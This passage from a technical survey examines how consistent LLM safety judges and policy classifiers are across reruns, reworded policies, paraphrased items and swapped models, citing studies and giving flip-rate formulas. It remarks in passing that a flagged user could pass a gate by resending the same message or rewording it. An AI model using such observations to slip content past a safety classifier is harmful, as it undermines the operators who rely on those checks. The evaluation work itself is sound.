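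A random seed fixes the sequence of draws. According to Hydari and Iqbal, this can make sampling repeatable if the model, context and decoder also stay fixed. A seed usually can't control batching or numerical routines on a service that someone else runs.

Even when a deterministic setting works as intended, it can mislead, because it keeps reproducing one output without showing what else the model could have produced. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. They had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated every judgment 100 times at five temperatures. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychology that is 1 when repetitions agree perfectly. Omega was 1 at temperature 0 and between 0.42 and 0.80 at every other setting. Lowering the temperature from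 1 to 0.25 didn't reliably raise omega, and for Llama 3 8B on one benchmark it fell from 0.63 to 0.53. Omega is designed for numerical scores, and the five lettered answers have no natural order, so the jump at temperature 0 is more informative than the exact values.

Greedy decoding of a one-word verdict returns whichever verdict is more probable. An item with a 0.51 probability of "violates" and an item with a 0.99 probability get the same verdict on every run, so both look perfectly stable in a rerun study. The difference between them is likely to reappear when someone rewords the policy. For a reasoning model, greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may end in a different verdict from the one most sampled runs would reach.

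### How often two runs will disagree

Suppose a configuration flags an item with probability p on every call, independently of its earlier verdicts. Two runs disagree if the first flags the item and the second clears it, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5. The expected flip rate for a set of items is the average of this quantity over the items.

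In a set of 1,000 messages, a configuration might never flag 900, always flag 60, and flag each of the remaining 40 half the time. Two runs will disagree on about 20 of those 40, so raw agreement is about 98%. But each run produces about 80 flags, and about 20 of them, a quarter, fall on messages that the configuration flags only half the time. If the classifier is an item gate that blocks whatever it flags, about one in four blocked users could have got through by sending the same message again.

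The same flip rate can arise in a completely different way. If the configuration flagged each of the 1,000 messages with a probability of about 0.01, two runs would also agree 98% of the time. But each run would produce only about 10 flags, and the next run would repeat almost none of them. Two runs can't show which of these situations holds for a given item. With R runs, of which m flag the item, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

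$$\frac{2m(R-m)}{R(R-1)}$$

On average this equals 2p(1 − p), so it estimates the disagreement for that item, and m/R estimates p. Plotting m/R for all the items shows whether a few uncertain items cause most of the flips.

A model can give different answers when the same call is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each, and calculated the share of runs on each task that departed from the most common choice. The average was 13.3% for one model and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Eight or more tasks, depending on the model, showed no changes, while eight had rates above 20%.

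Yagubyan calls the share of runs that depart from the usual verdict a flip rate, but two runs disagree more often than that. If the share is 14% on a yes-or-no question, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%, of the time. The calls were also not quite identical, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers. Both models often favoured one position, so some of the changes may come from the order.

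### Majority votes over reruns

An obvious remedy is to call the model three times and take the majority verdict. If each call flags the item with probability p, the majority flags it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers three flags and the second covers two. The table shows the result for three calls and for eleven.

| Chance that one call flags the item | Two single calls disagree | Majority of 3 flags it | Majority of 11 flags it |
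|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.648 | 0.753 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.896 | 0.988 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

If a single call flags a message with probability p = 0.8, taking the majority of three calls raises that probability to 0.896. At p = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 for any odd number of calls. In the example above, tripling the calls would leave the flip rate at 2%, because all the disagreement comes from the 40 messages at 0.5. Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions.

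For those messages, a split vote is more useful as a signal to involve a human reviewer. Three calls split two to one on 75% of items at p = 0.5, but also on 48% of items at p = 0.8, so this rule would send reviewers a fair number of items that more calls would settle.

A majority vote moves the verdict towards whatever the model usually returns, which may be wrong. If the model flags a real violation with probability 0.2, the chance that a majority of three catches it falls to 0.104. Across a test set, accuracy improves only if the model is right more often than not on enough of the uncertain items. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that accuracy improved in one test, where three open models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent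 ones.

| Model | Average of single runs | Majority of 3 | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude, on weak evidence, that turning off sampling hurts accuracy. The losses are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary sampled runs. The gains from voting are larger, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. Voting also helps only if repeated calls can return different verdicts. Three greedy calls that return the same verdict use three times as much compute as one and add no information about the item.

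### Designing a test-retest study

A test-retest study should keep the whole configuration fixed, including any retrieved material, and run it under the conditions in which the operator will use it. The operator should first turn off any reply cache, because many applications return a stored reply when the same request arrives again, which gives 100% agreement however variable the model is. It also helps to check that the provider honours the settings, for instance whether the model accepts a temperature at all.

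The test items should cover the range of lengths the gate will receive. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not affect one model's outputs at a length of 512 tokens, for any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the leading logits at more than half of the positions, though most of these changes were too small to alter the chosen token. A study that padded every item to 512 tokens would have missed the effect.

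The reruns should be spread over time, since calls made within one minute may all run under the same server load. But over a longer period, the provider may update the model between the first call and the last. One solution is to make several calls per item on each of several days. Disagreement within a day then measures jitter, and any extra disagreement between days points to a change in the service. Weng and colleagues checked whether three reruns were enough for their safety judges by comparing them with six. They collected a fresh set of three at the same time as the six, instead of reusing the original three, so that a model update would not be mistaken for an effect of the extra reruns. The scores changed slightly, but the interpretation stayed the same for every model.

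Some replies will contain no readable verdict, because the model refused, ran out of space or broke the output format. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, calculates its reliability figures only over cases with a gradeable verdict in every run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty instead put all missing verdicts into one category, so two failures count as agreement, and they acknowledge that this probably overstates reliability. Suppose that of 1,000 items, 20 flip and another 30 have a readable verdict in only one of two runs. Dropping the 30 gives a flip rate of 20/970, or 2.1%. Counting them as changes gives 5%. A live gate has to handle unreadable replies somehow, so the most realistic approach is to record the action it would have taken and report the failure rate separately. The record should also include automatic retries, because they can hide failures.

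Confidence intervals have to account for the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item. Ten runs on the 1,000 messages in the earlier example give 45 pairs of runs per message, or 45,000 comparisons in total. Treating these comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval for the flip rate of about 1.9% to 2.1%. Treating each message as a cluster gives about 1.4% to 2.6%, which is more than four times as wide. Researchers can get the wider interval with a simple method called the cluster bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw messages at random with replacement, keep all ten verdicts for each message drawn, and recalculate the flip rate. Extra runs help researchers identify which messages are uncertain, but they need a larger sample of messages to better estimate how common such messages are.

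### What repeat-run studies have found

Published results range from near-perfect to very poor consistency. At the high end, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 text completions from 0 to 10 for alignment with human interests. They report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between runs.

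The study closest to policy classification is by Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), who tested *PolicyGuard*, a contract-review system and not the coding-agent classifier of the same name. They checked five non-disclosure agreements against 95 company guidelines, for a total of 475 yes-or-no decisions, each verified by the company's legal team. In the simplest version, GPT-4.1 read the guideline and the contract and decided whether the contract complied. In the PolicyGuard version, they first converted each guideline into a logical formula. GPT-4.1 then answered narrow questions, such as whether the contract covers spoken disclosures, and a conventional program combined the answers into a verdict.

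| Study | Task | Runs and temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Choose the better of two conversations, or a tie (MT-Bench) | 3 at 0.6 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for three models |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Judge whether a summary is consistent with its article | 3 at 0.6 | Alpha 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 for the same models |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Score a completion from 0 to 10 | 3 at 0 | Intraclass correlation 0.977; 94% of scores identical |
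| *PolicyGuard*, direct prompt | Judge whether a contract follows a guideline | 10 at 0 | 76.1% correct in a single run, 69.1% correct in all ten |
| *PolicyGuard*, full system | Same | 10 at 0 | 93.4% correct in a single run, 92.1% in all ten; 97.0% of decisions identical |

The contract results show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. The 7-point drop for the direct prompt means that at least 7% of its decisions changed at least once in the ten runs, since only decisions that were right in some runs and wrong in others can contribute to the drop. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 8.9 points. The changes were concentrated in certain guidelines. Decisions on six of them were unstable in all five contracts under at least one of the prompts that left the verdict to the model, which Malik and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in how the guidelines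 applied to the clauses. In such cases, rewriting the guideline may help more than repeating the call.

The full system was much more stable, but some of its consistency came from repeating the same mistakes. *CliniCARE-Bench* points out that items with identical verdicts across runs include both those that are always right and those that are always wrong in the same way. PolicyGuard gave identical verdicts on 97.0% of the 475 decisions and was right every time on 92.1%, so the remaining 4.9%, or about 23 decisions, were wrong in all ten runs.

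The results in the table differ partly because they measure different things. Like alpha, the intraclass correlation depends on the mix of items. Schreiber and Goldstein balanced their sample among low, middle and high scores, which gives the model large differences to reproduce and raises the correlation. Figures that require all the runs to match also depend on the number of runs. An item that a configuration flags 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting three identical verdicts, but only a 35% chance of getting ten. PolicyGuard's 97.0% over ten runs is therefore a stricter result than Claude Haiku 4.5's 94% over three, although Haiku had eleven scores to choose from. Averages over pairs of runs, such as alpha, don't have this problem. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found no significant change.

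The choice of measure explains only part of the difference in consistency. Qwen3, the most consistent of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges on MT-Bench, made the same choice in all three runs only 61.3% of the time, far below Haiku's 94%. Qwen3 ran at a higher temperature, and choosing between two similar answers is often a close call, so more items are probably near p = 0.5. Temperature may have the smaller effect, since Haiku's scores moved by an average of only 0.21 points out of 10 when Schreiber and Goldstein raised its temperature from 0 to 0.3. The models also differ in age and ability. No study in the table changes the task, temperature and model one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

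Few studies have run dedicated guard models repeatedly on the same inputs. One of them, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), reports that Llama Guard 3 gave identical verdicts on every repeated case in one task, while general-purpose judges flipped on 4.0% to 8.6% of repeated cases. Such stability is plausible for a guard model that gives its verdict in a single token. Sandoval and Topcu, for example, ran Llama Guard 3 by comparing its probability of "unsafe" with 0.5, which involves no sampling. Guard models that write out their reasoning first, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may be less stable because sampled reasoning and rounding can both change their verdicts. An operator who plans to use one as a gate will probably have to measure directly how often its verdicts change between runs.

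## Rewording the policy and the instructions

A test-retest study covers only one version of the configuration. Someone else would have worded the same rule differently, so researchers also reword a text and run the same items through the classifier again. They can reword any of three texts.

| Text | Example of a rewording | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | "Users must not threaten others" becomes "Threatening others is prohibited" | The rater |
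| Instructions | "You are an expert reviewer" becomes "Evaluate the message below" | The rater |
| Item | "You'd better apologize" becomes "You ought to say sorry" | The thing rated |

If rewording the policy or the instructions without altering their meaning changes a verdict, the fault lies in the classifier, because the item stayed the same. A reworded item, however, is a different text, and a softer tone may be a real difference. Operators control the policy and the instructions, while users control the wording of items and can keep trying until one version passes.

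### Checking that a rewrite keeps its meaning

Weng and colleagues had a language model rewrite a safety policy for AI agents in five ways. They illustrate all five with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

| Type of rewrite | Effect on the clause | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless…" | Same |
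| Vocabulary | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent" | Same |
| Exception placement | States first that sharing with authorization is acceptable, then that sharing without it is a violation | Same |
| Strength | "The agent should avoid sharing private information…" | Weaker |
| Framing | Describes the safe behaviour first, then the unsafe | Default may shift |

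Three annotators compared 500 pairs of original and rewritten policies on six points: the force of the rule, the behaviour it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, which verdict applies in case of doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. Weng and colleagues certified a rewrite as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

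The procedure is strict, but some of the examples are still debatable. A home address is private without necessarily being confidential, and moving the exception turns an implied permission into an explicit one. If the annotators missed differences like these, some of the resulting flips are legitimate. The software that Weng and colleagues released checks only that a rewrite differs from the original, has a similar length and contains the verdict words, so a team that uses it without annotators has no check on whether the meaning changed.

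Others have used checks that take less work. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the rules of SafePyramid in invented vocabulary, their checklist required the same triggers to lead to the same outcomes and each exception to override the same rules. In *Text2NGAC* (2026), which introduces a system for turning written access rules into machine-readable ones, one model paraphrased 40 sentences from each of three collections and a second model screened the results. The second model rejected two to four of every 40 paraphrases, although the first had been told to preserve every actor, action and resource.

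### Separating wording from jitter

Some verdicts would have changed on a second identical call anyway. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract jitter from the flip rate to get the *excess flip rate*:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

GPT-5.4 mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts under the certified rewrites, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing had been reworded, an excess of 1.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts under the rewrites, about 4.3%, but its excess was larger, at 3.6 points, because it changed only 0.7% when nothing had been reworded.

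The subtraction works well for stable items and less well for uncertain ones. Suppose a classifier flags an item with probability p under the original policy and q under the rewrite. One call under each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the jitter under the original policy, 2p(1 − p), leaves

$$(q - p)(1 - 2p)$$

For an item that the classifier never flags under the original policy, the excess equals q, as it should. But if p is 0.5, the excess is zero whatever the value of q. If a rewrite raises the probability of a flag from 0.8 to 1, the excess is −0.12, because the new wording has made the verdict more consistent. An excess near zero is therefore weaker evidence of stability for a model with high jitter.

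Repeating the calls under both wordings makes it possible to separate the effect of rewording from jitter, the disagreement between repeated calls with the same wording. Let p and q be the probabilities that the classifier flags an item under the first and second wordings. Subtracting the average of the two jitter rates from the disagreement rate between wordings leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the two probabilities are the same.

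Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, apply a correction of this kind to judges that choose the better of two answers. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 items under 48 differently worded prompts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the disagreement between repeated calls from 35.4% to 0.6%, but the estimated effect of the prompt rose nearly fivefold. At temperature 0, the model always returns the more probable verdict. If its probability of choosing the first answer is 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, the two wordings therefore produce opposite verdicts every time. An operator who lowers the temperature to make verdicts repeatable may also make them depend more on the prompt's wording.

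### What certified rewrites did to five judges

Weng and colleagues took records of agents' actions from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections with human safety labels. The policy listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as assisting with illegal activity. Four small models judged each record three times under the original policy and once under each rewrite, all at temperature 0. GPT-5.4 mini judged 500 records, and the others judged 200 to 245 usable ones. The researchers later added a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, and repeated the experiment on the first four models with a second policy organized around ASSEBench's risk categories.

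The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points, except for jitter, which is a percentage.

| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Vocabulary | Exception moved | All three | All three, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
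| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Not tested |

The study's headline result is that certified rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond jitter. That figure is for DeepSeek when exceptions were moved, with a 95% interval of 3.2% to 14.6%. Gemini's figure for syntax changes was higher, at 10.4%, but it fell to 2.1% when Weng and colleagues collected fresh verdicts to check their number of reruns, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime. In the new collection, moving exceptions flipped 9.5% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 5.7% of Claude Haiku's beyond jitter, so the effect of moving exceptions is the more dependable finding.

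One of DeepSeek's flips concerns an agent that republished public-health material from a website. Human annotators labeled the record safe. DeepSeek returned "safe" in all three calls under the original policy and again under the syntax rewrite, and its explanation described harmless retrieval of public information. Under the vocabulary rewrite and the moved exception, it returned "unsafe" for the same record, and its explanations cited the website's copyright notice.

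GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips under any certified rewrite. This is encouraging, but its jitter was 6.3%, so the measure could miss changes on items the model labeled inconsistently even without a rewrite.

GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four small models under the first policy but the most sensitive under the second, where Claude Haiku was the least sensitive. Haiku's jitter rose from 0.7% under the first policy to 7.6% under the second. A model's low excess flip rate under one policy is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave under another.

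### The opposite control

A program that returns "unsafe" whenever a record contains the word "password" gives the same verdicts under every version of a policy, because it never reads the policy. Its excess flip rate is zero, so it passes the test above. To detect such a program, researchers have to change what the policy means and check whether the verdicts change accordingly.

Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of a policy covering the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict version forbids sharing user data unless the user has authorized that exact recipient. The lenient version forbids it only when there is clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or significant harm. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32.0% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, 35.0% of Gemini's, 59.0% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Of the 516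 changed verdicts across the five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe".

In Weng and colleagues' data, the small judges respond much more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording, although the paper concludes that they respond to both with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. DeepSeek flipped 70.5% of verdicts when the standard changed and 9.1% beyond jitter under its worst certified rewrite. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 32.0% and 6.4%. The response to wording should still be zero.

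A more serious problem is that we don't know how many verdicts should change between the strict policy and the lenient one. ASSEBench gives each record two human labels, one under a strict protocol and one under a lenient protocol. On records where the two labels agree, the judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. Either the judges changed too many verdicts, or Weng and colleagues' two policies differ more than the human protocols do. The policies do differ a good deal, since the strict one also includes an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient one includes an instruction to lean towards "safe".

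*Jev-Guard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for agents' actions, reports a smaller test that avoids this problem by giving every item a gold label under each version of the rule. The researchers edited five kinds of rule without retraining the model. The edits changed the correct verdict for 30 items and left it the same for another 30. The model outputs both a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and a separate safety verdict.

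| Output | Correct on items that should change | Correct on items that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safety verdict | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

When the researchers shortened the permitted time for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the first output stayed at "compliant" for all six items that now broke the rule. The safety verdict changed correctly for those items, but it also marked six lawful cases of keeping data for 14 days as unsafe. The test needs both kinds of item because each output made errors on only one kind.

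Policies also contain text that should not affect the verdict. Weng and colleagues added version numbers, review notes and similar metadata to their policies, and 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped. These figures include jitter, but 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", a more one-sided split than random variation would usually produce. An official-looking header may make the model apply a policy more strictly.

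### Flips on clear and ambiguous items

A flip is easier to excuse on a borderline case, because people disagree about those too. Weng and colleagues called a record ambiguous if its strict and lenient human labels differed, and clear if they matched. They called a flip unreasonable if it happened on a clear record under a certified rewrite. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips across the four small judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol.

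These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Three of the five rewrites were certified, and half of GPT-5.4 mini's labelled records were clear, so about 30% of its flips would have counted as unreasonable if they had been scattered at random. The actual share was 18%. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, two thirds of the records were clear, so the baseline is 40%. Claude Haiku's actual share was 31% and DeepSeek's was 43%, so only DeepSeek exceeded its baseline, by three percentage points.

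The shares also include jitter. GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more often under certified rewrites than under identical calls, so its 31% is what ordinary jitter would be expected to produce on a sample with many clear records. Weng and colleagues count it as a remaining failure of policy invariance, and it lowers the model's composite Policy Invariance Score. Unstable verdicts on clear cases are still a problem for operators, but rewriting the policy probably wouldn't fix them.

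Excess flip rates on clear records alone are better evidence. They were 2.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini (counting only readable replies), all statistically significant. For the first three models, the rates on ambiguous records were within about a point of these, so wording affected these small judges about as much on clear records as on ambiguous ones.

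### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

Instructions tell the model what role to take, whether to reason in steps, and how to format the answer. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied the instructions while keeping the definition of harm the same. Six models responded to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with such requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under each of 12 prompts. The prompts told it to examine the response claim by claim or judge it as a whole, with or without an expert persona, and each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

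The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful.

| Instructions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Whole response, expert persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Whole response, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The rate moved by 24.2 points between the lowest and highest prompts, and by up to 20.1 points between wordings of the same instructions. If a developer had set a release threshold of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under three of the 12 prompts. The range was 18.6 points for GLM-5 but only 2.1 for GPT-4.1, which rarely gave a response that any prompt counted as harmful. (A range over 12 prompts also tends to be wider than the gap between two prompts picked at random.)

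Most of the movement probably comes from requests for copyrighted text, where judgments moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 requests, so a swing of that size moves the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 6% to 18%. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a response that paraphrases protected text is harmful. The shared definition of harm, specific and actionable information that enables the behaviour, also seems a poor fit for song lyrics.

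Zhang calls the 12 prompts semantically equivalent, but nobody certified them, so their equivalence is uncertain. Some do look interchangeable, such as "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level," but the first gave a harmful verdict 17.8% of the time and the second 35.1%. The first had the lower rate even though "potential harmfulness" sounds, if anything, like the broader standard.

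The third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four rows, which suggests that the third wordings share some feature that raises the rate. Zhang points to phrases in the persona prompts, such as "seasoned content safety specialist", that may make the judge stricter. But the rate jumps in the same way for the prompts without a persona. The appendix reproduces the system prompts but only describes the accompanying user messages, so a difference in those messages could also explain the jump.

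Zhang did not repeat identical calls, so the jitter is unknown. It is unlikely to explain shifts of 20 points, because random flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out in a rate. The study also had no gold labels, so although the results show that the measured harmful rate depends on the judge's instructions, they don't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth.

Longer instructions often change the standard as well as the wording. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged whether answers to difficult questions were correct. Moving from a minimal prompt to detailed ones hardly changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5% across all designs. But the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Because the judges erred on only about 3.5% of items, this shift affected roughly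 one item in a hundred. The detailed prompts added rules and worked examples, so one would hope for a change in the kind of error. The same applies to a policy classifier whose instructions include examples of violations, because those examples are in effect part of the policy.

### Rewording the item

An item often has several parts, and researchers can reword one without changing the behaviour being judged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. They mainly studied translation, but as a control they reworded the user's request in English in six ways, including making it more casual, making it more polite and adding typing errors. The agent's actions stayed identical in all 1,220 steps.

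The researchers used a placebo as a baseline, adding a trailing space to the request and removing double spaces. This is a useful alternative to jitter for models that run with greedy decoding on the researchers' own servers. Such models may show no jitter, but an extra space can still change a close verdict. For general-purpose models, rewording flipped at most 1.4 points more verdicts than the placebo did. For the four models trained as agent guards, the average excess was between 1.3 and 3.5 points.

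Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable guard in the study, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request. Its stability under rewording therefore doesn't measure how well it interprets requests. The agent's actions were apparently enough to determine its verdicts in this set.

Rewording the text being judged itself produces more flips. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, and used six guard models to score how likely each version was to be safe. They grouped the original responses into three bins by score and counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases crossed the 0.5 threshold.

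| Guard model | Safe bin (0.75 to 1) | Ambiguous bin (0.25 to 0.75) | Unsafe bin (0 to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

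The bins seem to differ in the number of responses they hold as well as in width. A rate of 0.06% is possible only if the safe bin holds at least about 1,500 responses. The rates in the unsafe bins look like fractions of small numbers, since 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. If these bins are that small, a few responses could change each rate substantially.

Pinneri and Louizos weight the three bins equally, which gives Llama Guard 3 8B an average flip rate of 44.5%. But if 98% of responses fell in the safe bin and 1% in each of the others, paraphrasing would flip only about 1.6% of all responses. As with reruns, the rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, because a single crossing is enough to count a response as flipped.

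Some of the paraphrases were not equivalent. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote and checked them. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted as equivalent had human similarity ratings of at least 4 out of 5. A stricter confidence setting raised this to 92% but found under 7% of the true matches. In another test, with unusual styles, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The higher score is reasonable because the original could be a demand to exclude people, while the paraphrase is ordinary security advice.

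Some of the instability occurs even with good paraphrases. Llama Guard scored "I cannot assist with that" at 0.96 and "Let's move on to another topic" at 0.72, although both are harmless ways to decline. Pinneri and Louizos reduced such differences by fine-tuning the guards to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. Using the set's average score as the target produced few flips, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark. A more cautious target left more flips but raised accuracy for five of the six models.

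### Changes that come from the test itself

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that studies of prompt sensitivity often measure faults in their own scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. On a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when software scored the answers by the probabilities of fixed answer options. When a language model compared the written answers with the correct ones instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. On mathematics problems, where the software already recognized different ways of writing the same answer, the two methods gave similar results.

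Policy classifiers are less exposed to this problem because their verdicts are usually one or two fixed words, but they can still return unreadable replies. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini produced malformed output for 153 of 735 certified rewrites. Leaving these out gives the excess flip rate of 7.6% in the table above, but counting each as a flip gives 26.6%. Zhang's judge returned unreadable replies 4.6% of the time. Zhang reports that the main conclusions held under different ways of handling them. However, that check starts from a range of 6.4 points for GLM-5, compared with 18.6 in the main analysis, so it seems to use the data from a supplementary experiment with several judges.

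Hua and colleagues' findings apply more readily to averages than to single verdicts. Human annotators checked answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The answers to 73% of the questions were either always right or always wrong, and the other 27% switched between right and wrong at least once, even though average accuracy changed little.

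## Changing the model that gives the verdict

If an operator replaces the model but keeps the same policy and items, the new model may be more severe and flag more items overall. It may flag about as many items as the old one but choose different ones. It may also interpret the policy differently, in which case the two models usually disagree consistently about one kind of content.

The table shows two invented pairs of models, each judging 1,000 messages.

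| | Different items | Different severity |
|---|---|---|
| First model flags | 40 | 40 |
| Second model flags | 40 | 80 |
| Both flag | 10 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.65 |

In the left column, both models flag 4% of messages, so a system gate would treat them alike, but each model clears 30 of the 40 messages that the other flags. In the right column, the stricter model flags everything the other does and 40 messages more. Raising the stricter model's threshold might make that pair flag the same messages, but changing a threshold won't do so for the pair on the left, because those models rank different messages as the worst.

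*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of disagreement in an earlier generation of classifiers. The researchers trained a small toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which set some starting values and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as a published model. Any two copies disagreed on 8.3% of items on average, and 34.2% of items received conflicting verdicts from at least one pair. The larger figure grows with the number of copies, so 8.3% is the better guide to what happens when a platform swaps one copy for another. Some of the conflicts were over statements that human annotators had labelled unanimously. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge tossing a coin, but a deployed copy can give the same verdict on every call, and chance enters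 through which copy the company deploys.

Differences in severity can also depend on the subject. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined stock hateful phrases with the names of 125 groups and had seven moderation systems score the resulting 958,500 sentences from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. The systems define their scores differently, so this gap is not a difference in flag rates. The gaps between systems also changed with the target. OpenAI's moderation endpoint averaged lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on sentences about "woke people" (0.42 against 0.54) but higher on the same sentences about Christians (0.81 against 0.64). Adding a constant to one system's scores can't correct both gaps, although part of the reversal may come from OpenAI's scores being more spread out.

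Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's own. An operator who supplies a detailed policy may therefore see less disagreement between models than they did.

### Three guard models on the same responses

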